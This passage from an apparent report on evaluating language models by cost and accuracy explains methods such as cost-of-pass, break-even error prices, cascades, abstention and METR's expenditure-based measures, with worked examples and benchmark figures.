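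### At a fixed accuracy

An evaluator can instead set a target accuracy and compare the cost of reaching it. This suits a buyer with a standard to meet, such as a company replacing a system that gets 72% of questions right. Of the five systems, B is the cheapest that meets this target, at $0.10. For a target of 73% the cheapest is E, at $0.50, and for 75% it is D, at $0.90, so raising the target from 72% to 75% multiplies the cost by nine.

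*ActuBench* (Schmidt, 2026) tested 50 models on 100 multiple-choice questions about actuarial science, the mathematics of insurance and pensions. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, GPT-5 mini, o3 and o4-mini tied for first place with 98%. The cheapest of these four runs cost about nine cents and the most expensive over $1.50. A buyer who needs 98% on questions like these can simply choose the cheapest of the four.

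The choice changes if the buyer accepts one more wrong answer. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 97% when hosted by Cerebras, and its run cost less than a cent. The true saving may be smaller, because Schmidt's price list has no token price for Cerebras, while another host charged for the same model. Still, the cheapest choice depends on the answer to one question, and 100 questions are too few to distinguish 97% from 98%. A buyer with a firm target should consider every system whose accuracy could plausibly meet it.

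Models that tie near the top of the scale may also differ in ability. Schmidt gave the models another 100 questions, all calculations, with no answer options. The best score fell to 87%, and several leading models scored 10 to 15 points lower than on the multiple-choice questions. Models that are equally good at choosing an answer may differ in how well they calculate one, so a comparison at equal accuracy applies only to the kind of question tested.

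The cost ratio between two systems is the same at every target only if one score curve is the other stretched along the cost axis, so that D, for example, always needs three times B's budget. METR gives a reason to doubt this across generations of models, since newer ones can reach scores that older ones could hardly reach at any price. In the voting example, B meets a target of 72% for a third of what D costs at low effort, but if voting never takes B beyond 78%, no budget will get it to 80%.

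### On tasks that both systems solve

CAISI used another method in May 2026, when it compared the costs of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini only on tasks that both models had solved. It had looked for an American model of similar ability, and GPT-5.4 mini was the only one left after it excluded models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token.

DeepSeek was at least as accurate as GPT-5.4 mini on all seven benchmarks, with leads of up to seven points, and it was cheaper on five. If these costs held for each full benchmark, DeepSeek would dominate GPT-5.4 mini on those five, and a buyer would face a trade-off only on the other two.

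This method compares costs only on tasks that both models solved, so a model cannot look cheap just because it stops early on hard tasks. But it excludes every task that either model failed, and the number of those varies greatly between benchmarks. Each model solved about 32% of the tasks on CAISI's cybersecurity benchmark, so at least 68% of the tasks had no effect on the cost comparison. On the three mathematics competitions, both models scored at least 90%, and at least 87% of the problems counted toward the comparison.

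A model that used its whole budget of one million weighted tokens on every failed cybersecurity task would therefore appear to use no more tokens than one that stopped immediately.

This can even reverse a case of dominance. B dominates C in the five-system example, but their costs on 100 questions might break down like this:

| Questions | Number | B's cost per question | C's cost per question |
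|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | $0.08 | $0.05 |
| At least one wrong | 40 | $0.13 | $0.55 |
| All | 100 | $0.10 | $0.25 |

C costs almost 40% less than B on the 60 questions that both get right, but over all 100 questions it costs two and a half times as much and gets two fewer right.

The method also excludes tasks that only one model solves. If D solved everything B solved and 13 more questions out of 100, the comparison would leave out those 13, although they are the reason to pay for D. Choosing models of similar ability reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the table's example, B solves 12 questions that C misses, and C solves 10 that B misses.

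Comparisons of this kind can also go round in a circle. Take three systems and three tasks, where each pair of systems has one solved task in common:

- X and Y both solve the first task, for $1 and $2.
- Y and Z both solve the second, for $1 and $2.
- Z and X both solve the third, for $1 and $2.

X is then cheaper than Y, Y is cheaper than Z, and Z is cheaper than X. CAISI's comparison avoids this cycle because it has only two models, but an evaluator could not build a leaderboard from such pairwise comparisons.

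Tasks also have to count as either solved or unsolved. CAISI left out PortBench, its own test of translating programs between programming languages, because PortBench gives partial scores. It also left out ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini's run.

An evaluator could keep the comparison on tasks that both models solved, and also publish how many tasks only one model solved, how many neither solved, and what each model cost to run on them. A buyer could then see whether the model that is cheaper on the tasks both solved is also cheaper overall.

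### Cost-of-pass

Customers pay for failures, so it makes sense to include them in the cost of each success. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, do this by dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success:

cost-of-pass = C / R

Here C is the expected cost of one attempt at a problem, and R is the probability that the attempt is correct. The result is the expected cost of a correct answer if the system keeps trying until it gets one. To derive it, let n be the expected number of attempts. The system makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − R it fails and has to start again. If attempts are independent, it then needs another n attempts on average, so

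n = 1 + (1 − R)n

Solving this gives n = 1/R. Each attempt costs C, so the expected total is C/R. If the system can never solve the problem, R is zero and the cost-of-pass is infinite.

Dividing each system's average cost by its accuracy gives $0.03 for A, $0.14 for B, $0.68 for E and $1.06 for D. The number of correct answers per dollar is the reciprocal, so it ranks the systems in the same order. A produces 30 correct answers per dollar, B about 7, E about 1.5 and D about 0.9.

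Both measures heavily favour cheap systems, because prices can differ by any factor while accuracy cannot exceed 100%. D costs 45 times as much as A, so it would have to be 45 times as accurate to match A's cost-of-pass. Even a system that was always right would rank below A if it cost $0.04 per question.

The formula also applies to a single problem, but a benchmark contains many. If A always solves the same 60% of the questions, $0.03 is still the total cost of one run divided by the number of correct answers, but it is no longer the cost of solving any given question.

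### Adding a human expert

Erol and colleagues deal with unsolved problems by adding a human expert, who they assume is always right. For each problem, the *frontier cost-of-pass* is the lower of the expert's fee and the lowest cost-of-pass of any available model. They average this over all problems.

They estimated the fees from typical wages and working times. A graduate-level science question takes about 35 minutes at $100 an hour, so the fee is $58. They tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025, with eight attempts per problem. This table shows the average cost of a correct answer for a user who has the expert and one model:

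| Available solver | Two-digit addition | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | $0.02 | $3.50 | $58 | $20 |
| Expert and Llama-3.1-8B | $0.00005 | $0.19 | $18.58 | $15.33 |
| Expert and Llama-3.3-70B | $0.0002 | $0.16 | $18.58 | $10.67 |
| Expert and Llama-3.1-405B | $0.0007 | $0.14 | $10.43 | $8.67 |
| Expert and GPT-4o | $0.002 | $0.17 | $14.07 | $14.01 |
| Expert and o1 | $0.02 | $0.22 | $8.07 | $2.85 |
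| Expert and o3-mini | $0.001 | $0.11 | $8.18 | $2.03 |

Small models were the best value for addition, which almost every model could do. Despite their higher prices, reasoning models were the best value for the AIME competition problems. The frontier cost on AIME was 81% lower with all ten models than without the reasoning models. Large models made little difference to the mathematics results, but they lowered the frontier cost on GPQA Diamond's science questions by a third.

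Costs fell quickly as developers released these models between May 2024 and early 2025. Erol and colleagues fitted the costs with a curve that declines towards a fixed minimum. The cost above that minimum halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on AIME. On the easier and more factual tasks, most of the fall came with the first few models.

On hard problems, the figures in the table are almost entirely the expert's fees. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and Llama-3.1-8B's $15.33 equals the fee for 23 of them, averaged over all 30. On GPQA Diamond, Llama-3.1-8B was right in 18% of attempts, worse than guessing among four options, while Llama-3.3-70B was right in 46%. Yet both come out at $18.58, which equals the fee for 41 of the 128 questions, averaged over all 128. The ranking depends mainly on coverage, because a problem incurs no fee whether the model solves it once in eight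 attempts or every time.

The expert's wage also affects which model looks better. On AIME, o1 beat DeepSeek-R1 when the expert was paid American wages ($2.85 against $3.41), but R1 beat o1 with Indian wages ($0.84 against $1.29). Erol and colleagues point out that the fee acts as a penalty for failure, so a lower fee makes mistakes more tolerable. Cost-of-pass with an expert doesn't require users to say what a correct answer is worth to them, but the wage estimate has much the same effect.

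The frontier version also relies on hindsight. It assigns each problem to the cheapest model that can solve it and omits the cost of failed attempts by models that can't. A real buyer usually has to pay for some of those attempts to learn which models fail.

Erol and colleagues also tested ways of improving a model's answers. Majority voting with three or four answers never lowered the frontier cost. This follows from the definition of cost-of-pass. A vote over k answers costs kC, and its accuracy cannot exceed coverage, which is at most kR. Its cost-of-pass is therefore at least kC/(kR), or C/R, the cost-of-pass of a single attempt. This result is not evidence against voting, which is useful when nobody can tell which answer is right.

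Other methods did better. Having a model revise its own answers lowered the cost by 25% on GPQA Diamond. TALE-EP, in which the model estimates how many tokens it needs and then tries to stay within that number, lowered the cost by half on GPQA Diamond and by two thirds on GSM8K.

### The assumption of free checking

Cost-of-pass in its basic form treats recognising a right answer as free, which can lead to absurd rankings.

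A sixth invented system, F, is right 5% of the time and costs $0.001 per attempt. Its cost-of-pass is $0.001/0.05 = $0.02, the lowest of the six. F might be the best choice for a user who has a free and perfect proof checker, but a user without a checker gets 19 wrong answers for every right one and can't tell them apart.

If each check costs K dollars, the expected cost of a confirmed correct answer is (C + K)/R. This table shows how the ranking changes:

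| System | Free checks | $1 per check | $10 per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | $0.02 | $20.02 | $200.02 |
| A | $0.03 | $1.70 | $16.70 |
| B | $0.14 | $1.53 | $14.03 |
| E | $0.68 | $2.03 | $14.19 |
| D | $1.06 | $2.24 | $12.82 |

F is no longer the cheapest once a check costs more than about $0.0007. At $1 per check, the earlier figure for checking by hand, B is the cheapest. Above about $4.33 per check, D is the cheapest, because the user has to check fewer of its answers. Erol and colleagues note that users can add verification to the cost of each attempt, but their main results do not include it.

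An imperfect verifier would make F look even worse, since F produces far more wrong answers for it to accept by mistake. F's costs and delays are also unpredictable. It needs 20 attempts on average, but about 8% of the time it would still have no right answer after 50. Cost-of-pass is an average, so it does not reflect this risk.

Erol and colleagues demonstrated the problem by telling Llama-3.1-8B to choose a random option on multiple-choice questions. On GPQA Diamond, its cost-of-pass was $0.0002, compared with $8.07 for the best genuine attempt in their main results. They suggest several remedies, including charging for each failure and requiring the model to give the same answer after the options are reordered.

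They also suggest requiring several successes in a row. If a pass required answering the same question correctly in all three attempts, F's chance of passing would fall to one in 8,000 and its cost-of-pass would rise to $24. A would come first at $0.28, still well ahead of D at $4.40. This rule removes systems that succeed mainly by luck, but cost-of-pass still strongly favors cheap ones.

### Cost per success and cost per reliable task

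A stricter definition of a pass also changes the ranking of real agents. This table gives some of the costs behind the two frontiers in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, whose benchmark is called Thinkingbox. Each total covers 10,140 attempts at prices from September 2026, and the last two columns divide it by the two counts before them:

| Model | Total cost | Successful attempts | Tasks passed 20 times | Cost per success | Cost per task passed 20 times |
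|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $800 | 6,278 | 82 | $0.127 | $9.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | $870 | 6,628 | 128 | $0.131 | $6.80 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $544 | 3,819 | 16 | $0.142 | $33.98 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,721 | 5,913 | 231 | $0.291 | $7.45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $3,206 | 6,743 | 241 | $0.475 | $13.30 |

Of the eighteen models, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per success but ranked third on cost per task passed twenty times. When ranked by the second measure instead of the first, GPT-6 Astra rose from eighth to second, and Kimi K2.6 fell from third to ninth.

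Astra rose because 78% of its successful attempts were on tasks that it always passed, compared with 26% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol succeeded more often overall, but its successes were spread over many tasks that it sometimes failed. Average accuracy and cost-of-pass do not reflect this difference.

The costs in the last column include twenty attempts at every task, so they are not the price of a dependable result. A single attempt by Astra cost about $0.17. Doubling the number of trials would roughly double the total cost, and models would probably fail at least once in forty trials on some tasks they had passed in all twenty. The column is useful for comparing models that had the same number of trials, but not for forecasting spending.

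Thinkingbox also shows that a cheap model can have a high cost per success. MiniMax-M2.5 had by far the smallest total cost, $59, but it succeeded only 19 times, so each success cost $3.13, about 25 times as much as one by GPT-5.6 Sol. Cost-of-pass correctly ranks MiniMax-M2.5 near the bottom.

### Area and hypervolume

Some summaries avoid choosing one budget by covering a whole range of them. The area under a score curve is one example. For a system with a single accuracy a and cost c, the area up to a maximum budget M is

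a × (M − c)

This counts the system's accuracy as zero at any budget too small to run it. Dividing the area by M gives the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to M.

*Hypervolume* applies the same idea to a whole frontier. On a chart of accuracy and cost, it is the area under the frontier's staircase, bounded by a reference point that the evaluator chooses, here zero accuracy at a cost of M. The name comes from problems with more than two objectives, where the region has more than two dimensions.

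The choice of M can reverse the ranking, and so can the scale of the cost axis. The last column below uses a logarithmic axis from $0.01 to $1, on which a system's area is a × log₁₀($1/c):

| System | Area up to $1 | Area up to $10 | Area from $0.01 to $1, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.59 | 5.99 | 1.02 |
| B | 0.65 | 7.13 | 0.72 |
| E | 0.37 | 7.03 | 0.22 |
| D | 0.09 | 7.74 | 0.04 |

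D ranks last when the maximum budget is $1 and first when it is $10, although the systems are the same. With a maximum of $1, B beats A on a linear cost axis, but A beats B on a logarithmic one. Hypervolume also depends on the range. Removing D from the frontier reduces the area by 1.5% if the range ends at $1 and by 12% if it ends at $10.

If one system is at least as accurate as another and costs no more, its area is at least as large for any M. This makes hypervolume useful for checking whether a frontier has improved, provided the reference point stays the same. It is less suitable for ranking systems when neither dominates, because the ranking then depends on the reference point.

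The range and scale of the cost axis imply an assumption about how much users will spend. A linear axis from $0 to $1 gives half the weight to budgets above $0.50, while a logarithmic axis from $0.01 to $1 gives half to budgets below $0.10. A company that knows how much its customers are willing to spend could weight the budgets accordingly, so that the average describes the accuracy those customers would get. But it would have to get that information from its customers, because the chart shows only how the systems performed.

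## Choosing by the value of a correct answer

A buyer who can say what a wrong answer costs can rank any two systems without first fixing a budget or a target accuracy. Call that amount the error price, λ. A system with cost c and accuracy a then has an expected loss per question of

c + λ(1 − a)

The first term is the cost of running the system, and the second is the average cost of its mistakes. The buyer should choose the system with the lowest total.

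### The break-even error price

Suppose Y is more accurate than X but also more expensive. Setting their expected losses equal and solving for λ gives the error price at which the buyer is indifferent between them:

λ = (c_Y − c_X) / (a_Y − a_X)

This is the extra spending per error avoided. Above it Y is the better choice, and below it X is. B costs $0.08 more per question than A and avoids 12 more errors per hundred questions, so the break-even price is $0.08/0.12, or about $0.67. Between B and D it is $0.80/0.13, or about $6.15. The expected losses per question at four error prices are:

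| System | λ = $0.10 | λ = $1 | λ = $10 | λ = $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **$0.06** | $0.42 | $4.02 | $40.02 |
| B | $0.13 | **$0.38** | $2.90 | $28.10 |
| E | $0.53 | $0.76 | $3.10 | $26.50 |
| D | $0.92 | $1.05 | **$2.40** | **$15.90** |

A is best when an error costs less than $0.67, B when it costs between $0.67 and $6.15, and D when it costs more. E is never best, because it beats B only when an error costs more than $20 and beats D only when an error costs less than about $3.64. E is off the convex hull for the same reason.

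In the customer-service tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $11.35 more than GPT-5.6 Luna over the whole run and passed 16 more tasks. By the same formula, Flash is the better choice if a failed task costs the shop more than about $0.71. A duplicate payment that an employee has to find and reverse probably costs more than that. But the break-even price is only as reliable as the gap in accuracy. If Flash's true lead were four tasks instead of 16, the break-even price would be $2.84.

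The error price must include everything the buyer loses when a right answer becomes a wrong one. If a right answer is worth v dollars and a wrong one does h dollars of harm, the error price is λ = v + h. This sum is enough to rank the systems, but the buyer needs both values separately to decide whether to use any of them. With v = $1 and h = $5, the error price is $6 and B ranks first, but using B would lose the buyer an average of $0.78 per question, so it would be better to leave the questions unanswered.

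Cost-of-pass, the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success, implies an error price. A ranks ahead of B, D and E on this measure, exactly as it would for a buyer whose error price was A's own cost-of-pass, about three cents.

### Pricing errors and delay

Zellinger and Thomson build their method of economic evaluation on this idea and add prices for delay and for unanswered questions. The full loss for a question is

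C + λ_L·L + λ_E·(1 if the answer is wrong) + λ_A·(1 if there is no answer)

Here C is the dollar cost, L is the delay, and the three λs are what the user would pay to avoid one second of delay, one error and one missing answer. A hospital that uses a model to take medical notes might value avoiding an error at more than $100 and avoiding a minute's delay at $1. An online shop might value avoiding a search error at only $1, but every tenth of a second of delay drives customers away.

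They show how to estimate an error price with an example from medical diagnosis. The average malpractice payout is about $500,000, and about two thirds of claims follow a genuine error. They assume one claim per 100,000 diagnoses and one error per 100 diagnoses. The chance that an error leads to a claim is then

(2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100) = 1/1,500

Multiplying by the payout gives $333 per error, although the paper also describes the estimate as about $1,000. Both figures are well above $6.15, so D would be the choice among the five invented systems. The estimate covers only what errors cost a doctor in lawsuits. Most errors never lead to a claim, and a patient harmed by one would put its cost far higher.

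### When reasoning models are worth their price

Zellinger and Thomson tested the method on 500 of the hardest MATH problems, all with numerical answers. They compared three reasoning models with three models without built-in long reasoning. The reasoning models made far fewer errors but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to ten times as long.

The paper gives two different error prices at which reasoning models become the better choice: $0.01 in the abstract and conclusion, and $0.20 in the results. Both figures remain in Zellinger's doctoral thesis, *White Elephants and Cash Cows* (2026), which reprints the paper. The $0.20 figure compares the average reasoning model with the average non-reasoning model, which is not a choice any buyer faces.

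Figures for individual models are more useful. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, published them for four models on the same questions, and the last column below applies the break-even formula to them:

| Model | Error rate | Cost per question | Time | Beats Llama 3.1 405B above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 2.8% | $0.0095 | 126 s | $0.02 |
| o3 | 3.8% | $0.019 | 68 s | $0.06 |
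| DeepSeek R1 | 5.8% | $0.079 | 90 s | $0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (no long reasoning) | 30.6% | $0.0036 | 12 s | |

The break-even price varies fifteenfold with the choice of reasoning model. It would also be higher if the comparison were with Llama 3.3 70B, which did better than the larger Llama model when each ran alone. Even so, all of these prices are small. If a person has to spend five minutes redoing the task after a mistake, the mistake costs more than $0.20 at any wage above $2.40 an hour.

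Delay matters more than the inference bill here. o3 takes 55 seconds longer per question than Llama 3.1 405B. At $10 a minute, equivalent to a wage of $600 an hour, that delay costs $9.20 and raises the break-even error price from $0.06 to about $34. For reasoning models at this price of delay, the paper gives a break-even error price of $10 in the introduction and $100 in the results. Delay also affects the choice between reasoning models. Qwen3 dominates o3 on cost and accuracy, but if each error costs $10, o3 is the better choice once delay costs more than about 11 cents a minute.

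Zellinger and Thomson conclude that companies automating meaningful human work should typically use the most powerful model available, because errors cost so much more than inference. This follows for single questions that cost a few cents, but it is less clear for agents. In the software-repair results discussed earlier, the most accurate run cost $136.62 more than a cheaper one and solved seven more tasks, so it breaks even if each additional solved task is worth about $19.50. The benchmark was also too small to rule out chance as the reason for the lead. A software company might still pay that much to avoid a failed repair, but it would need to estimate what a failed repair costs.

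### Cascades

A cascade sends every question to a cheap model first and forwards only those on which that model's confidence score is low. In the experiments, this score was the probability the cheap model gave to "yes" when asked whether its own answer was correct, and low-confidence questions went to Qwen3.

How well this works depends on whether the cheap model doubts the right answers. Zellinger and Thomson write the cascade's error rate as

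(1 − p)·e_s + p·e_b + Cov(D, E_b) − Cov(D, E_s)

- p is the share of questions passed on.
- e_s and e_b are the error rates of the small and big models.
- D is 1 when the small model passes a question on and 0 otherwise.
- E_s and E_b are 1 when the small or big model would get the question wrong.

The first two terms give the error rate if the cascade passed questions to the big model at random. The last term is the improvement from passing on questions that the small model would have got wrong. The third term partly offsets that improvement, since those questions tend to be hard for the big model too.

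Suppose B passes 40 of 100 questions to D, including 22 of the 28 that B would get wrong, and D gets ten of the 40 wrong. The cascade makes 16 errors, six from B and ten from D. It costs $0.10 + 0.4 × $0.90 = $0.46 per question. It beats B when an error costs more than $3 and beats D when an error costs less than $44, so it is the best choice over a wide range of error costs. If B passed 40 random questions to D, the cascade would make about 23 errors for the same $0.46, and it would not be the best choice at any error cost.

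With delay left unpriced, sending every question straight to Qwen3 was generally better than using a cascade once an error cost more than $0.10, for two of the three small models. Pricing delay at $0.50 a minute raised that threshold to $10, because a cascade answers easy questions quickly. With Llama 3.1 405B as the small model, the cascade beat Qwen3 at most combinations of prices, including error prices up to $10,000. Llama's answers were poor, but it was much better than the other two small models at identifying its own wrong answers.

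The results at the highest error prices depend on very few questions. Each test used 250 problems, on which Qwen3 alone would make about seven errors. At $10,000 per error, getting one more problem right lowers the expected loss by $40 per question, which is thousands of times the cost of running the models. Llama 3.1 405B also graded all the answers, which could make it appear better at judging its own work than it is, though it had the reference solution when grading.

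### Leaving questions unanswered

Accuracy and cost are not enough to describe a system that may decline to answer. Suppose D declines 20 of 100 questions, including ten of the 15 it would have got wrong. It now gets 75 right and five wrong. Its accuracy falls from 85% to 75% on the whole benchmark but rises to about 94% on the questions it answers. Neither figure shows whether the change is an improvement, because that depends on what happens to the 20 questions it declined.

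The share of questions answered is therefore a third quantity. Some papers call it coverage, which is unrelated to coverage in repeated sampling. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) extends domination to include it, so that one system dominates another if it is no worse on error rate, cost and abstention rate, and better on at least one. The frontier becomes a surface, and more pairs of systems go unranked because each system is better than the other on at least one of the three measures.

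Prices combine the three quantities into one again. At $10 per error and $2 per unanswered question, D's expected loss falls from $2.40 to $1.80 when it declines those 20 questions. If an unanswered question costs more than $5, D should answer everything. For a single question, the system should decline when the chance of a wrong answer exceeds λ_A/λ_E. If a person can take over for $5 and an error costs $50, the system should decline when the chance of error is above 10%. C. K. Chow analysed this kind of choice in the 1950s for machines that read scanned business documents.

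Zellinger and colleagues tested letting the small models in a cascade decline questions before the expensive model has run. This often works because questions that confuse a small model tend to confuse a large one. On average over six benchmarks, early abstention raised the abstention rate by 4.1% and cut cost by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0%. The combined loss fell by only 2.2% on average, with results on individual benchmarks ranging from a 7.3% fall to a 2% rise. Most of the benefit went to users who care about cost and do not mind unanswered questions.

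*Fail Fast, or Ask* sends the questions a model declines to a human expert. Zellinger and Thomson used the length of the model's reasoning as the warning sign, since models tend to write more on questions that are hard for them. Handing over the 7.5% of questions with the longest reasoning cut Qwen3's error rate on the rest from about 3% to 1%. That is roughly four human answers for each error avoided, so handing them over saves money if an error costs more than about four times the expert's fee per answer. The calculation assumes, as the paper does, that the expert is always right and answers instantly. The same signal did not help o3, so a buyer would have to test it on each model.

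### Expenditure-adjusted scores

A user can also use an error price to choose how much to spend on a system whose score depends on spending. METR's July 2026 review of capability measures describes this choice with a utility function U(s, x), the value to the user of a score s obtained by spending x. Combinations of score and spending that the user values equally form an indifference curve. The best amount to spend is at the point where the system's curve of score against spending touches the highest indifference curve it can reach.

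METR's *expenditure-adjusted score* turns the result back into a score. It is the score ŝ that, if it were free, would be worth as much to the user as the system at its best level of spending:

U(ŝ, 0) = max over x of U(s(x), x)

With a constant error price, the indifference curves are straight lines and the formula becomes

ŝ = max over x of [s(x) − x/λ]

The following table applies it to the earlier example, in which B can take a majority vote and D can run at low or high effort:

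| Setting | Accuracy | Cost | Adjusted, λ = $5 | Adjusted, λ = $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, one answer | 72% | $0.10 | 70% | 71% |
| B, vote of three | 76% | $0.30 | 70% | 73% |
| B, vote of nine | 77% | $0.90 | 59% | 68% |
| D, low effort | 75% | $0.30 | 69% | 72% |
| D, high effort | 85% | $0.90 | 67% | 76% |

Each system is scored at its best setting. At $5 per error, B leads 70% to 69%, and D's best setting is low effort. At $10 per error, D leads 76% to 73%, and its best setting is high effort. The comparison doesn't require a common budget, because each system is scored at the spending level that suits the user.

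### Human spending as the yardstick

The adjusted score still requires someone to put a value on accuracy. METR instead uses what people charge for the same improvement. If a person would need $2,000 to reach the result that an agent reaches for $500, the agent has saved $1,500. METR calls the largest such gap, over all levels of agent spending, the *expenditure saving*. When human results rise in proportion to spending, ranking agents by this saving gives the same order as ranking them by an expected loss in which λ is the human price of one unit of score.

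The expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an agent still matches a person, comes from the same two curves but doesn't measure how much the agent saves. At the horizon, the agent and the person achieve the same result for the same money, so the agent saves nothing. If people charge $2,500 per 1% gain, an agent that gains 1% for $500 and then gets stuck has a horizon of $2,500, but it saves $2,000 if it stops at $500.

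METR (2026) measured this horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two leading contributors, who estimated that six improvements totalling 9.8% had taken about 140 hours of work. The interviews and a language model's estimates from the code together suggested about 16 hours per 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

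Six models then tried to improve on the 78th record, 85.56 seconds, with a budget of up to $10,000 each. Experiments on rented chips made up 70% to 90% of most bills. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but METR found none when it measured their solutions again, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speedup, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. The contest's maintainer judged that only 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's were good enough to adopt, but the horizons don't take this into account.

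The results depend heavily on the estimated price of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Reducing the human price by 60%, from $2,500 to the lowest price of $1,000, cuts Opus 4.8's horizon by 96% and puts GPT-5.5 ahead, although METR considers the order roughly preserved. The $1,000 price is plausible given how uncertain the estimate is. The interviews covered six improvements, and one contributor left out about 500 hours of thinking and discussion over the year. Counting those hours would raise the human price and lengthen the horizons.

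Using human performance as the standard also fails when agents beat people at every budget, because the curves never cross. The saving can then grow without limit. For such cases, METR suggests comparing the cost of reaching a fixed score, which brings back the problem of choosing the score.

### Earlier work on limited computation

In 1971, the mathematician I. J. Good defined a form of rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Choosing between systems by expected loss applies the same principle, because it weighs better answers against the cost of getting them.

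Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, considered a robot that has to identify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The longer it analyzes an image, the more likely it is to be right, but other objects are also arriving. They proposed *anytime algorithms*, which can be stopped at any moment and return answers that tend to improve with time. A *performance profile* shows how the value of the answer grows with computation, as a score curve does for a language model. When every profile has diminishing returns, the robot should always work on the object for which the next moment of computation adds the most value. A company with a fixed token budget could divide it among questions by the same rule if it could predict each question's curve.

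Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the *value of computation* as the expected improvement in the final choice from one more step of reasoning, minus the cost of that step. A computation that cannot change the choice has no benefit, even if it increases confidence. In a majority vote of nine answers, for example, the last four are wasted once the first five agree. If errors have a price λ, a system should continue as long as λ times the expected gain in its chance of being right exceeds the cost of continuing.

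But estimating that gain also takes computation. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that deciding what to think about can be harder than the original problem. They therefore judge whole programs instead of individual decisions. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if no other program would do better on the same hardware in the same environment. A buyer who compares systems on a representative set of questions does something similar on a small scale, choosing the best available program for the whole workload. By this standard, a fixed effort setting can beat a clever router if the router costs more to run than it saves.

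### When the error price is hard to state

Many buyers do not know what an error costs them. A rough estimate is often enough, because they only need to know which side of a break-even price they are on. A buyer who knows only that an error costs between $20 and $2,000 can choose D without estimating further. Zellinger and Thomson recommend tables that show the best model over a range of prices, and they found that the choice often stayed the same over much of the range. If a buyer's range includes a break-even price, the buyer should use the average cost of an error rather than the most likely one, because the expected loss is linear in λ. A 90% chance that errors cost $1 and a 10% chance that they cost $91 gives an average of $10, so D is the right choice, even though B is better at the most likely cost of $1.

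The cost of an error also differs between questions. Suppose 90 of 100 questions cost $1 to get wrong and the other ten cost $91. The average is again $10, which favours D if each system is equally accurate on both kinds of question. But if all 28 of B's errors were on $1 questions, and five of D's 15 were on $91 questions, the expected loss per question would be $0.38 for B and $5.55 for D. METR makes a related point that pass rates may be an adequate summary if every task is equally valuable or if all agents find the same tasks hard. Otherwise, the evaluator should report accuracy separately for high-stakes and low-stakes questions.

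A buyer who can recognise the expensive questions in advance can send the $1 questions to B and the $91 questions to D. If accuracy does not depend on the stakes, the expected loss is then about $1.80, compared with $2.40 for D alone and $2.90 for B alone.

It is harder to defend assuming that every error adds the same loss where reliability matters. METR notes that going from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. Suppose a report needs 20 correct figures, and any wrong figure makes it worthless, at a loss of $100. One system gets each figure right 95% of the time for $0.10, and another gets it right 99% of the time for $1. Spreading the $100 over 20 figures gives an error price of $5. At that price, the expected loss per figure, including running costs, is $0.35 for the cheaper system and $1.05 for the more expensive one, so the cheaper system looks better. But if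 errors are independent, the cheaper system would spoil 64% of reports and the more expensive one only 18%. With running costs included, the expected losses per report are about $66 and $38, so the more expensive system is better.

METR suggests measuring reliability in nines, −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. On this scale, going from 90% to 99% counts the same as going from 99% to 99.9%. That suits someone who values each tenfold reduction in failures equally, but it would mislead a buyer who pays a fixed amount per error, for whom the first step is worth ten times as much as the second. In the report example, it is simpler to apply the expected-loss formula to the whole job, replacing c with the cost of a report and a with the chance that all 20 figures are right.

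## How the frontier moves over time

The break-even error prices in the last section depend on current costs, which change quickly. Developers release new models every few weeks, often better and cheaper than the ones they replace, so a frontier describes the systems available on a particular date.

### Following a fixed accuracy

An evaluator can measure the movement by choosing an accuracy level a and following the lowest cost of reaching it:

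m(a, t) = the lowest cost per question of any system available at date t with accuracy of at least a

On a chart with cost on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, the lowest cost of reaching accuracy a is where a horizontal line at height a first meets the staircase-shaped frontier. Progress moves that point to the left.

Suppose a developer releases G, a new system that scores 86% for $0.09. Among the invented systems, G dominates B, C, D and E, so only A and G remain on the frontier. The lowest costs change as follows:

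| Accuracy level | Before G | After G | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $0.02 (A) | $0.02 (A) | none |
| 72% | $0.10 (B) | $0.09 (G) | 10% |
| 85% | $0.90 (D) | $0.09 (G) | 90% |

The same release can look like a tenfold price cut at one accuracy level and no progress at another. Any claim about how fast AI is getting cheaper therefore needs to include the accuracy level it applies to, or the levels it averages over.

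### Price per token and cost per question

Many accounts of falling prices track the price per token instead. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or roughly threefold a year. The price of economy models halved every 1.10 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years. These figures do not hold accuracy fixed, so they leave out much of the gain, such as the ability of a cheap 2026 model to answer questions that no 2020 model could.

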